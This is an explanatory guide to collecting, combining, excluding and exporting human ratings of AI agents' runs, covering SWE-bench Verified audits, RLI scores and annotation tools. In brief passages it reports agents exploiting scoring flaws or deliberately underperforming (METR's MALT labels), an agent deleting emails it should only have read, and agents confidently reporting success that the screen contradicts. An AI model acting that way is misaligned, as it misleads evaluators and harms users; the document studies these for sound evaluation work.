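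3. Use these rates to work out how likely each run is to be a success. For the four runs that only A failed, multiply the overall share of successes by the probability of the three ratings if the run is a success: 0.60 × 0.17 × 1 × 1 = 0.100. Do the same for failures: 0.40 × 1 × 0.375 × 0.375 = 0.056. The chance of success is 0.100 / (0.100 + 0.056) = 64%.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now counting each of these four runs as 0.64 of a success and 0.36 of a failure. Their chance of success falls to 45% in the second round and eventually approaches zero. The labels of the other 36 runs don't change.

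The success rate falls from 60% to 50%. By the final estimates, A catches every failure, while B and C each miss half of them. The evidence is the 12 runs on which B and C disagree, where A sides with whichever of them says "fail".

In general, for any number of labels, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out, step 3 is

P(label k | ratings) ∝ π_k × θ_1(k) × θ_2(k) × … × θ_M(k)

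where π_k is the estimated share of runs whose true label is k, and θ_m(k) is how often rater m gives such runs the rating in question.

The multiplication is valid only if the raters' errors are independent once the true label is known. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that the method also assumes that raters behave consistently and that only the true label affects their errors. An extension called GLAD drops the last assumption by estimating each item's difficulty as well as each rater's ability.

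When raters share mistakes, the method can rank the most accurate rater as the least accurate. Suppose B and C still miss half of the 20 failures, but now they miss the same ten. All three raters pass 20 runs, all three fail 10, and A alone fails the other 10. The method concludes that B and C make no mistakes and that A wrongly fails a third of the good runs. It estimates a success rate of 75%, when the true rate is 50%.

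Kohli's AI judges had this problem. On the first dataset, Dawid and Skene's method was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a simple majority vote. On another, it did a little better than the majority vote, but closed only about a tenth of the gap between the majority vote's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

The method also needs enough runs of each kind. In RLI's first round, the best agent completed six projects, far too few to estimate how often each rater recognises a success. An evaluator could learn more by giving every rater the same twenty deliverables with known faults.

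### SWE-bench Verified and the most severe rating

OpenAI used the most severe rating each problem received to build SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark whose tests METR later compared with maintainers' judgments. Some problems in the original SWE-bench were impossible to solve fairly. One asked for a fix to an option that the software ignored, but its tests required a warning whose exact wording the description never gave.

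According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen problems, with three developers reviewing each problem. They first had to pass a test based on 50 problems that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* asked the developers to rate, from 0 to 3, whether the description was clear enough and whether the tests would accept all reasonable solutions. A description got a 1 if it left some gaps but had a sensible interpretation, and a 2 if it was unclear what a successful solution would look like.

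OpenAI excluded a problem if any one developer rated it 2 or 3 on either question. Suppose each of the three developers independently flags 70% of bad problems and 10% of good ones. This rule then removes 97% of the bad problems and 27% of the good ones, whereas a majority vote would remove 78% and 3%. Losing good problems is acceptable when there are plenty to choose from, and OpenAI acknowledged that the filter was probably too strict.

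Developers flagged 38.3% of the problems for their descriptions and 61.1% for their tests. OpenAI excluded 68.3% of the problems for these or other serious faults, then selected 500 of the rest, keeping as many of the hardest as possible. GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. It also rose among problems of similar difficulty, which suggests that OpenAI had removed impossible problems and not just hard ones.

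The developers often disagreed. In *SPICE*, Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025) reduced the published labels to "acceptable" and "not acceptable" and calculated a Krippendorff's alpha of only about 0.2 for the descriptions and 0.41 for the tests. Since 61.1% of problems were flagged for their tests, an alpha of 0.41 implies that the three developers were split on roughly 40% of all problems. So in about two-thirds of the flagged cases, at least one developer had seen no serious fault in the tests.

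Better training probably wouldn't have helped much. Oliva and colleagues spent a week practising with OpenAI's published labels, then labelled 840 similar problems themselves, with two people per problem. This took about 882 hours. They met weekly to discuss their disagreements, yet alpha never reached 0.67, the minimum they considered acceptable. They had particular trouble with software projects they didn't know well.

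OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name that wasn't in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify.

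These 82 problems had all passed the strict filter of 2024. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the auditors picked problems that a strong model found difficult. But the 82 mean that at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 problems are faulty, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's earlier statement that its error rate was "relatively low". If all 82 were impossible to solve fairly, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, compared with the best published score at the time of 80.9%.

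Taking the most severe of three ratings can't reveal a fault that all three developers overlook. The developers saw the original solution next to its tests, and a test that requires a certain function name looks natural beside code that uses that name. The instructions warned them about this, but a warning may not be enough. Having someone write a different correct solution and run the tests on it would probably have exposed more of these faults. The 2026 auditors may also have been stricter, and with six or more per problem, there were more chances for one to object.

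OpenAI also stopped because models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training, which better labels could not have prevented. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included information from the software's release notes that it had seen in training.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 problems are broken. The audit's automated filter selected 286 suspicious problems, and five engineers reviewed each one. They formed their own judgment before seeing the automated analysis, which reduces the risk of anchoring, and referred disagreements for further review. The engineers judged 249 problems to be broken, while the automated analysis found 200. Neither count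 covers the 445 problems the filter did not select.

### Error or information

Voting, adjudication, and Dawid and Skene's method all assume that each run has one correct label. Some researchers think this assumption is often false, and that disagreement between raters can show that the run or the rules are ambiguous.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested this on texts from 14 political science studies. They each labelled the same 100 texts per study without discussing them, and 13 AI models labelled those texts using the same instructions. In the seven studies where the people agreed most, the models matched a person's label about 89% of the time if the other two people agreed, and 66% of the time if they didn't. Two randomly drawn models gave different labels about 25% of the time on texts that divided the people, and 7.5% of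 the time on texts where all three people agreed.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity, and that human labels shouldn't automatically take precedence over a model's. But people and models can also disagree on a hard question that has only one right answer, such as a long multiplication. The fact that they struggle with the same texts therefore shows that the texts are hard, but not that more than one label is correct.

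Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one study. Alpha among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. These three people had written the new instructions and were labelling the same texts for the second time, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. But most of the recent models, which had no such practice, also agreed better with the people. Unclear rules must therefore have caused a good part of the original disagreement, and the evaluator could have prevented that part.

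Agreement between models is also a poor sign that a text is clear. In Kohli's main dataset, disagreement among the models on an item correlated only weakly (0.30) with disagreement among the 100 people. When all nine models gave the same label, it differed from the human majority's label 9% of the time.

An evaluator can often find out why raters disagree about an agent run by showing each rater what the others noticed. If a rater passes a run and then fails it after seeing the false refund promise, the first rating was a mistake. If two raters have the same facts but one measures the distance to a hotel in a straight line and the other along the walking route, the rules need to specify which distance to use. If they understand the rules in the same way and still disagree about whether a client would accept a logo, real clients would probably disagree too, and a single label would leave out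 information the client would want.

### Publishing the split

An evaluator can publish both the majority label for each run and the number of raters who passed it. In this invented example, five raters judge 100 runs by each of two agents.

| Raters who passed the run | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 55 | 20 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 16 |
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 24 |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 26 |
| 1 of 5 | 3 | 12 |
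| 0 of 5 | 35 | 2 |
| Majority success rate | 60% | 60% |

Both agents also receive the same share of "pass" ratings, 60%. But the raters usually agree about A's work, while they often disagree about B's. A company that needs work that all five raters would pass gets it from A in 55% of runs and from B in only 20%. A company that can have someone touch up a mediocre draft might prefer B, since all five raters rejected just two of its runs.

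Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range for the success rate. The lower end counts all ambiguous cases as failures, and the upper end counts them all as successes. If the evaluator treats runs with a three-to-two split as ambiguous, A's range is 58% to 62% and B's is 36% to 86%. A vote only roughly shows which runs are ambiguous, so it is better to have someone read the disputed runs and decide whether more than one label is defensible.

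The split among three raters on a single run is little evidence of how divided clients in general would be. If half of all clients would accept a piece of work, three randomly chosen clients would still all give the same verdict a quarter of the time.

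## Excluding runs, raters and ratings

Evaluators have good reasons to leave some data out. A run cut short by a power cut is not evidence of how well the agent performs, and neither is a rating from somebody who never opened the files. But an exclusion changes the score if it removes failures and successes at different rates. Runs that are going badly are more likely to crash, so exclusions tend to raise the agent's score.

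### Runs broken by the environment

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI models judge agents' runs on websites, phone apps and desktop programs. An automatic filter discarded collected runs with persistent anti-bot blocks, network failures or frozen machines before people labelled the rest. Labelling and reviewing the remaining runs took about 800 hours, so the filter saved work. It is also meant to ensure that a "failure" label means the agent failed, not its environment.

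However, the filter also removes some failures that agents caused. Sun and colleagues mention that an agent's own actions can crash a program or leave the system unresponsive, but they don't say how many of the discarded runs failed this way.

Suppose an agent makes 100 runs, with 50 successes, 30 ordinary failures and 20 crashes. The agent caused 15 of the crashes, for example by loading a video that was too large for the program. If the evaluator excludes every crash, the success rate is 50 out of 80, or 63%. If the evaluator excludes only the five crashes that the agent didn't cause, the rate is 50 out of 95, or 53%. The crashes that the agent caused are failures from a user's point of view, even if the evaluator classes those runs as invalid.

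Blocked websites raise a similar problem. Sun and colleagues keep a run if the agent retries and gets past an initial block, and discard it if the block persists. Suppose two agents each make 100 runs and meet a block in 30 of them. Agent A gets past 20 blocks and agent B gets past 4, and both succeed in half of the runs they can continue. If the evaluator discards the runs that stay blocked, A has 45 successes in 90 runs and B has 37 in 74, so both score 50%. If those runs count as failures, A scores 45% and B scores 37%. Discarding them hides A's greater success at getting past blocks, which may be what users want from an agent.

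This matters less for OSReward than it would for a ranking of agents, because it uses the runs to test automated graders. But the 43% success rate among its runs does not estimate how often the agents succeed. Some environment failures also get past the filter. Raters could tag a failed run as caused by something outside the agent's control, but those runs still count as failures.

To find out whether an agent caused a crash, an evaluator can repeat the agent's actions on a fresh machine. If the crash recurs at the same step, the agent probably caused it. The evaluator can also compare crash rates across agents. If three agents crash in 3% of their runs and a fourth crashes in 15% on the same machines, the fourth is probably causing most of its own crashes.

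Repeating a broken run is usually better than dropping it, provided that the evaluator doesn't repeat only failures. Suppose an agent that succeeds half of the time fails 50 of 100 runs. If the evaluator blames a slow website for 20 of the failures and repeats only those, about 10 will succeed, and the score will rise to 60%. Repeating every run from the slow period, including the successes, avoids this.

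### Files that won't open

RLI counts a corrupt or empty deliverable as a failure. Scale AI reports that 17.6% of failed projects had such files. If that share held for Manus, which led RLI's first round with an automation rate of 2.5%, excluding those projects would have raised its rate to about 3.0%.

Files that raters can't open should count as failures, since a client can't use a corrupt file and the agents know in advance which formats the raters can open. Evaluators should exclude a file only if the viewing software is at fault, which they can usually check by opening it in the program that normally handles it. If it opens there, they should have it rated there rather than lose the run.

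### Fable 5's 22 missing projects

Sometimes an evaluator can't complete the missing runs. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US government barred non-US citizens from using it, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone until 1 July, as the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* recounts. The suspension interrupted RLI's evaluation, so the first published score covered only 218 of the 240 projects.

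An evaluator can still work out how far the missing projects could move the score. With s successes, m missing runs and N runs in total, the success rate must lie between

s / N and (s + m) / N

For Fable 5, with an inferred 35 successes, the lower bound is 35 / 240 = 14.6% and the upper bound is 57 / 240 = 23.8%. The gap between the bounds always equals the missing share, which is 9.2 percentage points here. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives only the lower bound.

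| Treatment of the 22 projects | Inferred successes | Projects counted | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 35 | 218 | 16.1% |
| Count all as failures | 35 | 240 | 14.6% |
| Count all as successes | 57 | 240 | 23.8% |
| Score published later | 38 | 240 | 15.8% |

Even the worst case left Fable 5 in first place, but a rival with 20% would have made the order uncertain.

The upper bound assumes that Fable 5 would have passed all 22 missing projects, which is very unlikely for an agent that passes one project in six. If its success rate on the missing projects was between half and double its rate on the others, it would pass about two to seven of them, and its overall score would be between 15.4% and 17.5%. This narrower range is reasonable only if the projects went missing for reasons unrelated to Fable 5's chances of passing them. The government's concern was cybersecurity,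 which is unrelated to projects such as bathroom plans. However, a project could take up to 24 hours, so slow projects were more likely to be unfinished when access ended. According to 新智元, the Center for AI Safety responded that the missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty.

The Center for AI Safety's later score supports that account. If the first 35 verdicts didn't change, Fable 5 passed 3 of the remaining 22 projects, compared with between 3 and 4 expected from its earlier rate. The Center hasn't published these counts, but they are the only whole numbers that fit its percentages.

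The provisional score still circulates. The Center's newsletter reported that Fable 5 had completed 16.1% of RLI projects but didn't mention the missing ones, and the website Human Progress quotes the same figure from an earlier version of the post. Printing "35 of 218" next to the percentage would have made the missing projects hard to overlook.

The same bounds work for missing ratings, and the range is often narrower than the share of runs missing a rating. Suppose three raters judge 100 runs by majority vote, but one leaves before rating the last 30. If the other two agree on 24 of those, the missing ratings can't change the majority verdict on those runs. Only the other six are uncertain, so the range is 6 percentage points wide instead of 30.

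### Raters who fail the checks

Evaluators usually decide whether to exclude a rater based on the rater's accuracy on known-answer items, speed and agreement with other raters. Each of these criteria can exclude good raters along with bad ones.

Speed is a poor guide to which ratings to exclude when some failures are obvious. A rater can reject an empty folder in seconds but needs many minutes to confirm a success. Suppose 100 ratings include 40 passes and 60 failures, and 20 of the failures took under two minutes because there was nothing to look at. Deleting every rating under two minutes raises the success rate from 40% to 50%, although all the deleted ratings were correct. It is better to look for raters who pass complicated deliverables quickly.

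Agreement with other raters is an even riskier basis for exclusion. If only one rater opens the 3D model and the others judge it from an attractive picture, that rater will often disagree with them. Excluding that rater as an outlier raises agreement but makes the ratings worse. Low agreement is a good reason to reread some of a rater's justifications, but not to exclude the rater automatically.

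If a rater must be excluded, the evaluator should replace all of that person's ratings, including those that look plausible, because someone who guessed on half of the runs will have guessed some correctly. Limiting how much each person rates also reduces the damage a careless rater can do. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) presents UPHELD, a collection of 30,715 replies, mostly written by AI models, with five ratings each. No rater judged more than 2,000 replies, so a single careless rater could have supplied at most 1.3% of the ratings, spread over 6.5% of the replies.

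### Answers written by a chatbot

A rater who is paid per run has an incentive to paste the record into a chatbot and copy its verdict. The usual checks are designed to catch careless people, whose mistakes differ from a chatbot's, so they may miss copied verdicts. Sun and colleagues' tests of 27 AI models suggest what such verdicts would look like, but they did not include raters who copy from chatbots.

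Verdicts copied from a chatbot would probably look reliable. The best models agreed with one another at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.71, which is "substantial" on the usual scale. When the same model judged the same run again, with some randomness in its answers, only 6 to 9% of verdicts changed. Two raters who each consult a chatbot could therefore pass both an agreement check and a consistency check.

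They would also make the agent look better than it is. Taken together, the models wrongly accepted failed runs three times as often as they wrongly rejected successful ones. GPT-5-mini, a cheap model that a rater might well use, recognised 93.8% of the successes and 80.2% of the failures. In OSReward, 43% of the runs succeeded, but GPT-5-mini's verdicts would give a success rate of about 52%.

Easy known-answer items wouldn't catch a rater who copies a model's verdicts. GPT-5-mini was right about 98% of the time outside the 284 runs that Sun and colleagues singled out as hard, a figure calculated from its accuracy on the hard runs and on the whole set. Failed runs that read like successes work better, because GPT-5-mini recognised only 46.5% of the failures among the hard runs. If a check contains ten such runs and requires a rater to reject at least eight, someone copying GPT-5-mini would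 pass about 3% of the time. Someone copying Claude Opus 4.8, which recognised 69.7% of the failures, would pass about 37% of the time, and newer models will presumably do better.

An honest person who recognises 70% of these failures would also pass the check only about 38% of the time. These runs had initially misled some of the trained raters too. So a check hard enough to stop a good chatbot also excludes many decent raters.

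It may help to choose items on which people and chatbots tend to make different mistakes. The models relied heavily on the agent's own account of its actions. Removing that text changed 22.7% of their verdicts, whereas changing the selection of screenshots changed only 5 to 7%. If the agent confidently reports success but the screen shows an unsaved file, the run should therefore mislead a chatbot more often than a person who looks at the screen. Evaluators can also record which files a rater opened, or call a few raters and ask them to explain a verdict.

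Software meant to detect AI-written text provides weaker evidence. Suppose 20 of 100 raters copy their verdicts from a chatbot, and the software flags 15 of them along with 8 of the 80 honest raters. More than a third of the flagged raters did not copy, and five who did are missed. Some of the honest raters who were flagged may have judged the run themselves and used a chatbot only to correct their English. The evaluator should therefore state in advance which uses of AI are allowed, and treat a flag as a reason to investigate. Undetected copying is especially harmful when the ratings are later used to test an automated grader, because the grader may then be compared with verdicts from its own model family.

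### Keeping only the items raters agree on

An item can deserve exclusion even if every rater did good work. A task without a clear request has no correct result, so any label raters were forced to choose would be meaningless. Sun and colleagues had three people label 1,128 runs. They sent the 282 runs on which the three disagreed to two senior reviewers, and dropped 109 runs because of remaining quality problems. If all 109 were disputed runs, as their description suggests, the share of disputed runs fell from 25% to 17%.

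Dropping disputed items makes an automated grader look better. In UPHELD, professional scriptwriters wrote conversations, AI models suggested their own versions of the next reply, and five people compared each suggestion with the scriptwriter's reply. Subasic and colleagues then checked how often a yes-or-no grader matched the raters' most common score.

| Raters who gave the most common score | Grader's accuracy |
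|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 75.5% |
| 3 or 4 of 5 | 80% |
| 5 of 5 | 93% |

All five raters agreed on only about a quarter of the items. The grader's accuracy was 93% on those items, which were the easiest. If its accuracy on the rest was between 75.5% and 80%, its overall accuracy was between 80% and 83%, so an evaluator who published only the 93% would overstate it.

Items that are easy for people tend to be easy for a grader too. Subasic and colleagues included random replies and rephrased versions of the scriptwriter's own reply, and the raters agreed most on those. A grader that can tell a random reply from a paraphrase may still be bad at judging a reply that covers half of the right content. An evaluator also doesn't know which new items raters will agree on until several people have rated them, so using a grader only on those items saves no work.

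Part of the gap may come from the labels, though. When only two of five raters agree, their score can be the most common by chance, and a grader that chooses a different score may be reasonable. The 75.5% could therefore understate how well the grader performs. This is a reason to report the disputed items separately, as Subasic and colleagues do.

OSReward's results show a similar difference. Claude Opus 4.8 judged 89.7% of all runs correctly but only 69.7% of the 284 hard ones, most of which the raters had disagreed on. This means it was right on about 97% of the others. The hard set was also designed to contain a larger share of failed runs, so disagreement between raters doesn't explain the whole difference.

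Agents' scores can change even more. In the earlier example with five raters, agents A and B both had a majority success rate of 60%. If the evaluator keeps only the unanimous runs, A scores 55 out of 90, or 61%, while B scores 20 out of 22, or 91%. B appears far better because raters disagreed about most of its runs and the evaluator excluded those runs.

Such a filter is acceptable for training data but not for test data, which must include doubtful cases because the grader will have to score them in use. Sun and colleagues built a separate collection for training graders and kept only the runs on which nearly all of several AI judges agreed, about 85% of those judged.

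Excluding a single rating can matter more than its effect on the average suggests. OSReward's raters scored how closely each successful run kept to the user's intentions, with 0 for lasting harm such as deleting emails that the agent should only have read. One of the 440 runs received a 0, and Sun and colleagues removed it as a safety concern. This raised the average only from 0.931 to 0.933, but it also removed the data's only example of an agent completing the task while doing lasting harm.

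Excluding nothing can also distort the ratings. UPHELD instructed raters to give an unreadable reply 3 out of 5 for content, the same score as a reply with some of the right information. A separate "cannot judge" option would have distinguished the two.

### Rules to fix in advance

An evaluator who has seen the scores will notice problems more easily in low-scoring runs. Evaluators should therefore write down the exclusion rules below before anyone computes a success rate.

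- Name the error messages that count as an environment fault, and say how often a broken run may be repeated. The limit should be the same for every agent.
- Have someone decide on exclusions from the technical log, without seeing the agent's name or the ratings.
- Treat a crash of unknown cause as the agent's failure, and publish a second score without these crashes.
- Set the pass mark for raters, and decide who will redo the work of those who fall short.
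- Exclude an item only for a fault in the task itself, such as a missing input file, and then exclude it for every agent.
- Choose a limit, perhaps 5% of runs, above which the report must give the best and worst cases next to the score.

No list of exclusion rules covers everything, and an evaluator may discover halfway through that a website has closed. The evaluator can add a rule at that point if they disclose the change and also report the score under the old rules.

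### One agent under four rules

In this invented example, an agent makes 100 runs. The raters unanimously pass 44 runs and unanimously fail 21. They disagree on another 20, and a majority of raters passes 6 of those. Ten runs crash, four of them because of the environment, and the other five runs produce corrupt deliverables because the agent saved them incorrectly.

The second rule in the table best describes the agent's own performance, since it removes only the runs that the environment broke. A competitor that scored 60% with no exclusions would beat the agent under the first three rules and lose to it under the last.

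| Exclusion rule | Successes | Runs counted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude nothing, and count crashes and corrupt files as failures | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| Exclude the four crashes caused by the environment | 50 | 96 | 52% |
| Exclude all crashes and corrupt files | 50 | 85 | 59% |
| Exclude all crashes, corrupt files and disputed runs | 44 | 65 | 68% |

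## Storing, exporting and reporting the ratings

An evaluator should keep every rating exactly as the rater gave it, and flag excluded ratings instead of deleting them. Without the excluded ratings, nobody can recompute an agent's score under a different exclusion rule.

### One row per judgement

The most useful format is a plain table with one row for each combination of rater, run and question. Each row contains:

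- the task, the run and the version of the agent
- the question and the version of the rating scheme
- a code for the rater
- the score, the label and the rater's justification
- the time the rater spent
- the stage, meaning whether the rating dates from before or after adjudication
- an exclusion flag

In this invented example, lawyers L1 and L2 judge whether lease summaries are usable, and L3 settles a disagreement. The table omits the question, the agent version and the scheme version because they are the same in every row.

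| Task | Run | Rater | Score | Label | Justification | Minutes | Stage | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lease 1 | 1 | L1 | 1 | usable | Dates, rent and repairs correct | 31 | before | no |
| Lease 1 | 1 | L2 | 1 | usable | Matches the lease | 27 | before | no |
| Lease 2 | 2 | L1 | 1 | usable | Complete | 24 | before | no |
| Lease 2 | 2 | L2 | 0 | not usable | Leaves out repairs | 12 | before | no |
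| Lease 2 | 2 | L3 | 1 | usable | Repairs are on page 2 | 15 | after | no |
| Lease 3 | 3 | L1 | | | Task files lack the amendment | 4 | before | yes |

The success rate is calculated from one final label per run, which is the adjudicated label if there is one and otherwise the label both raters agreed on. Runs 1 and 2 are both usable and run 3 doesn't count, so the agent succeeded in 2 runs out of 2, or 100%. Raw agreement is calculated only from the rows from before adjudication. L1 and L2 agreed on run 1 but not on run 2, so their raw agreement is 50%. Two runs are far too few for either figure to mean much, but the same steps work for larger sets of runs.

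A script that averages the score column gets 80%, because run 2 has three rows, which still include L2's mistake. If the script also counts the blank as a zero, it gets 67%.

The minutes each rater spent can help explain a disagreement. L2 spent less than half as long on the second summary as on the first and missed a paragraph, so someone should probably reread L2's other quick rejections.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has separate fields for an evaluation's score and its label. A score without a label can be ambiguous. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* gives the example of a score of 1, which could mean "relevant" in one evaluation and "not relevant" in another.

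The version of the rating scheme matters because a small change in wording can change the score, as with the two ways of measuring the distance to a hotel. Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI evaluations, gives each evaluation a version such as 3-A. According to its *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time*, the number changes when new results are no longer comparable with old ones, and the letter changes when only the interface changes. The same system would work for rating schemes.

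The evaluator also needs a separate list of all the runs that raters were supposed to judge, because a run that nobody rated has no row in the ratings table and would otherwise go unnoticed.

### What the tools keep and lose

Potato, an open-source annotation tool, can display an agent's run step by step and ask about the whole run, single steps or marked passages. Its Parquet export has one row per item and rater and one column per question, with an empty value where a rater did not answer (Potato's *Export Formats* lists the columns). Its CSV files have one column for each option of a single-choice question. An empty cell under "success" can mean that the rater chose "failure" or skipped the question, and only the other options' columns show which.

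Neither format contains the adjudicated labels, so an evaluator who uses the ordinary export after adjudication gets all of the disagreements without their resolutions. The resolutions are in a separate file, which also shows whether the adjudicator adopted a rater's answer or gave a new one. For agent runs, Potato can also produce a summary with one row per run. This is convenient in a spreadsheet, but calculating agreement requires the tables with one row per rater.

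Label Studio, a tool from HumanSignal, stores more about how each rating was made. Its full JSON export includes the rater's ID, the time spent in seconds, the date, and whether the rater skipped the item. A smaller version, JSON_MIN, omits the fields specific to Label Studio, and the sample in HumanSignal's *Export annotations and data from Label Studio* contains no rater or time. Someone who archives only the smaller file may later be unable to tell the raters apart.

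The fields that Potato and Label Studio list for their exports don't include the version of the rating scheme. An evaluator can add it to the task data, which both tools can export with the ratings.

Inspect, a framework for running AI evaluations developed by the UK's AI Security Institute, mainly handles automated scoring, but people can correct the scores afterwards. According to Inspect's *Log Files*, the log then keeps the old value and records who changed it and why. This works well for corrections but badly for independent opinions. If an evaluator enters three lawyers' ratings as successive edits, the success rate reflects only the third lawyer's rating, and the other two stay in the edit history, where few people will look.

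Inspect can store several ratings of one run side by side, but most of its methods for combining them keep only the result, such as the average or the most common score. Inspect's *Scoring Metrics* recommends the "collect" option, which keeps every rating, for computing Krippendorff's alpha. Exporting a log to a table with one row per run keeps the score but leaves out the explanation unless the evaluator asks for it (Inspect's *Log Dataframes*). Rescoring an old log adds the new scores to the existing ones by default, but an overwrite mode removes the old scores (Inspect's *Scoring Workflow*).

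OpenTelemetry's record is the most compact, with fields for the evaluation's name, score, label and explanation, but none for the rater, the time spent, the scheme version or the stage. Evaluators can add fields, but other programs won't be able to interpret them. The record should be attached to the operation being rated or, failing that, to the ID of a single model response. An agent's run can contain hundreds of responses, and the ID alone doesn't show whether the rating applies to one of them or the whole run. The newer list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* has the same four evaluation fields. The definitions now have their own repository, according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, so anyone using them should note which version they used.

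Potato or Label Studio is therefore better for collecting human ratings, and Inspect is better for storing the runs. Each run must have the same ID in both tools so that ratings can be matched to what the agent did.

### Errors in exported data

Suppose an agent has written 100 lease summaries and two lawyers have rated 90 of them. The final labels are 54 "usable" and 36 "not usable", so the success rate is 60%. The following errors could occur as the ratings move from the rating tool to the report.

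| Error | Computed success rate | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The script reads blanks as zeros | 54% | The score covers 100 runs, but only 90 have ratings |
| The software has no number for the label "usable" | 0% | Every score is zero, even where the justification is full of praise |
| The script treats 1 as the bad score and 0 as the good one | 40% | Justifications contradict the scores |
| A saved filter hides 18 usable summaries | 50% | The export contains 72 rated runs instead of 90 |
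| The export contains 40 runs twice, including 32 successes | 66% | The same rater, run and question appear in two rows |
| Adjudicated labels overwrite the originals | 60% | The two lawyers agree on every single run |
| The script averages the codes for types of fault | 60% | The report gives an "average fault" of 2.4 |

The last two errors don't change the success rate, so checking that rate won't reveal them. An average fault code of 2.4 is meaningless if 2 stands for a wrong date and 3 for an outdated rent.

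Some blank scores ought to count as failures, but not all. Inspect's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four runs: one correct, one incorrect, one in which the scoring crashed, and one in which an AI grader gave an unreadable verdict. Inspect leaves out the last two and reports 50%. Counting them as zeros would give 25%. In general, an agent's unreadable answer counts as incorrect, whereas a grader's unreadable verdict leaves the run without a score. The same rule makes sense for human ratings, since an agent shouldn't lose points because a rater didn't submit a rating.

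Averaging repeated attempts can hide missing scores. If an agent attempts a task twice, and one attempt is correct and the other has no score, Inspect by default gives the task an average of 1.0 and lists it as scored. An evaluator has to look at the individual attempts to find the missing score.

Software that turns labels into numbers can also fail without a warning. Inspect converts its own labels for correct, partially correct and incorrect to 1, 0.5 and 0, and it also accepts "yes" and "no". It turns an unfamiliar label such as "pass" into 0 unless the evaluator defines it (Inspect's *Custom Scorers*). Most people would be suspicious of a 0% success rate, but a mixture of labels is more dangerous because it can produce a believable score. If 34 of the 54 good summaries have the label "yes" and the other 20 have "pass", the agent scores 38%.

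Converting ratings to numbers involves a judgement even when it is done correctly. If partial success counts as 0.5, ten half-finished floor plans score the same as five finished ones and five empty folders, although no client would value the two sets equally.

On a five-point scale, reversing the scores turns an average of 4.2 into 1.8, which is easy to spot. If only one of two raters reversed the scale, the overall average is 3.0, which looks ordinary. The problem can still be detected from the agreement figure, which will probably be below zero.

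Filters are a particular risk in Label Studio because an evaluator can export a snapshot using the filters of an open tab. If a colleague set up that tab to review failures, the snapshot may contain mostly failures. By default, snapshots include tasks without annotations, while the direct export in the open-source version leaves them out. In *Exporting Tasks Without Annotations*, Lux and Hoge discuss a project with 350 tasks in which the export contained only the annotated ones. In an evaluation, the missing tasks could be the hard cases that raters had put off.

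When someone restarts an interrupted evaluation, Inspect writes a second log and reuses the completed runs from the first. A script that reads every log in the folder may therefore count those runs twice. This can raise the score, because runs that finish early tend to be the easy ones. Reading only the logs of completed evaluations avoids the problem.

Sometimes the tool itself introduces errors. Earlier versions of Potato exported every box drawn on an image with a position and size of zero in three of its export formats, and dropped polygons altogether. The developers' tests still passed because they used hand-made data in a format that the rating page never produced. An evaluator could have found the problem in a few minutes by opening ten ratings on screen and comparing them with the exported rows. The ten should include a skipped item, a changed answer and an adjudicated case, since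 ordinary ratings are the least likely to be exported incorrectly.

### Releasing the ratings

Most evaluators publish a percentage, and some publish the final label of each run. Publishing each rater's labels lets other people check the work. Because OpenAI released the individual ratings behind SWE-bench Verified, Oliva and colleagues could calculate how much the developers agreed. The published totals for RLI's first round allow only a rough estimate of kappa. With the individual ratings, anyone could compute kappa exactly and find out how many projects would pass if all three raters had to approve.

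METR's MALT dataset contains records of agents' runs, with labels for behaviour that can distort an evaluation, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring or deliberately underperforming. Releasing the run along with the label lets readers look at what the agent did and decide whether they agree with the label. But if a run has only a single final label, readers can't tell whether the people who labelled it disagreed.

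To protect the raters, the evaluator has to remove names, email addresses and account IDs before releasing any data. Deleting the ID column would make it impossible to see whether one rater is much stricter than the rest, so it is better to replace each ID with a random code and store the key separately or destroy it. Label Studio can remove user details from a snapshot, but the evaluator should check whether the resulting file still distinguishes the raters. The evaluator should also check Inspect's edit history, which records the name of whoever changed a score.

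Replacing a rater's name with a code doesn't help if the rest of the row identifies the person. Only one maintainer of pytest took part in METR's study of SWE-bench patches, so if a table had listed the project next to each rating, anyone who knew who had taken part could have identified all of that person's verdicts. Merging small groups, for example into "other projects", solves this but loses some detail. Exact times can reveal when and roughly where somebody works, while the number of minutes spent on each rating is usually harmless.

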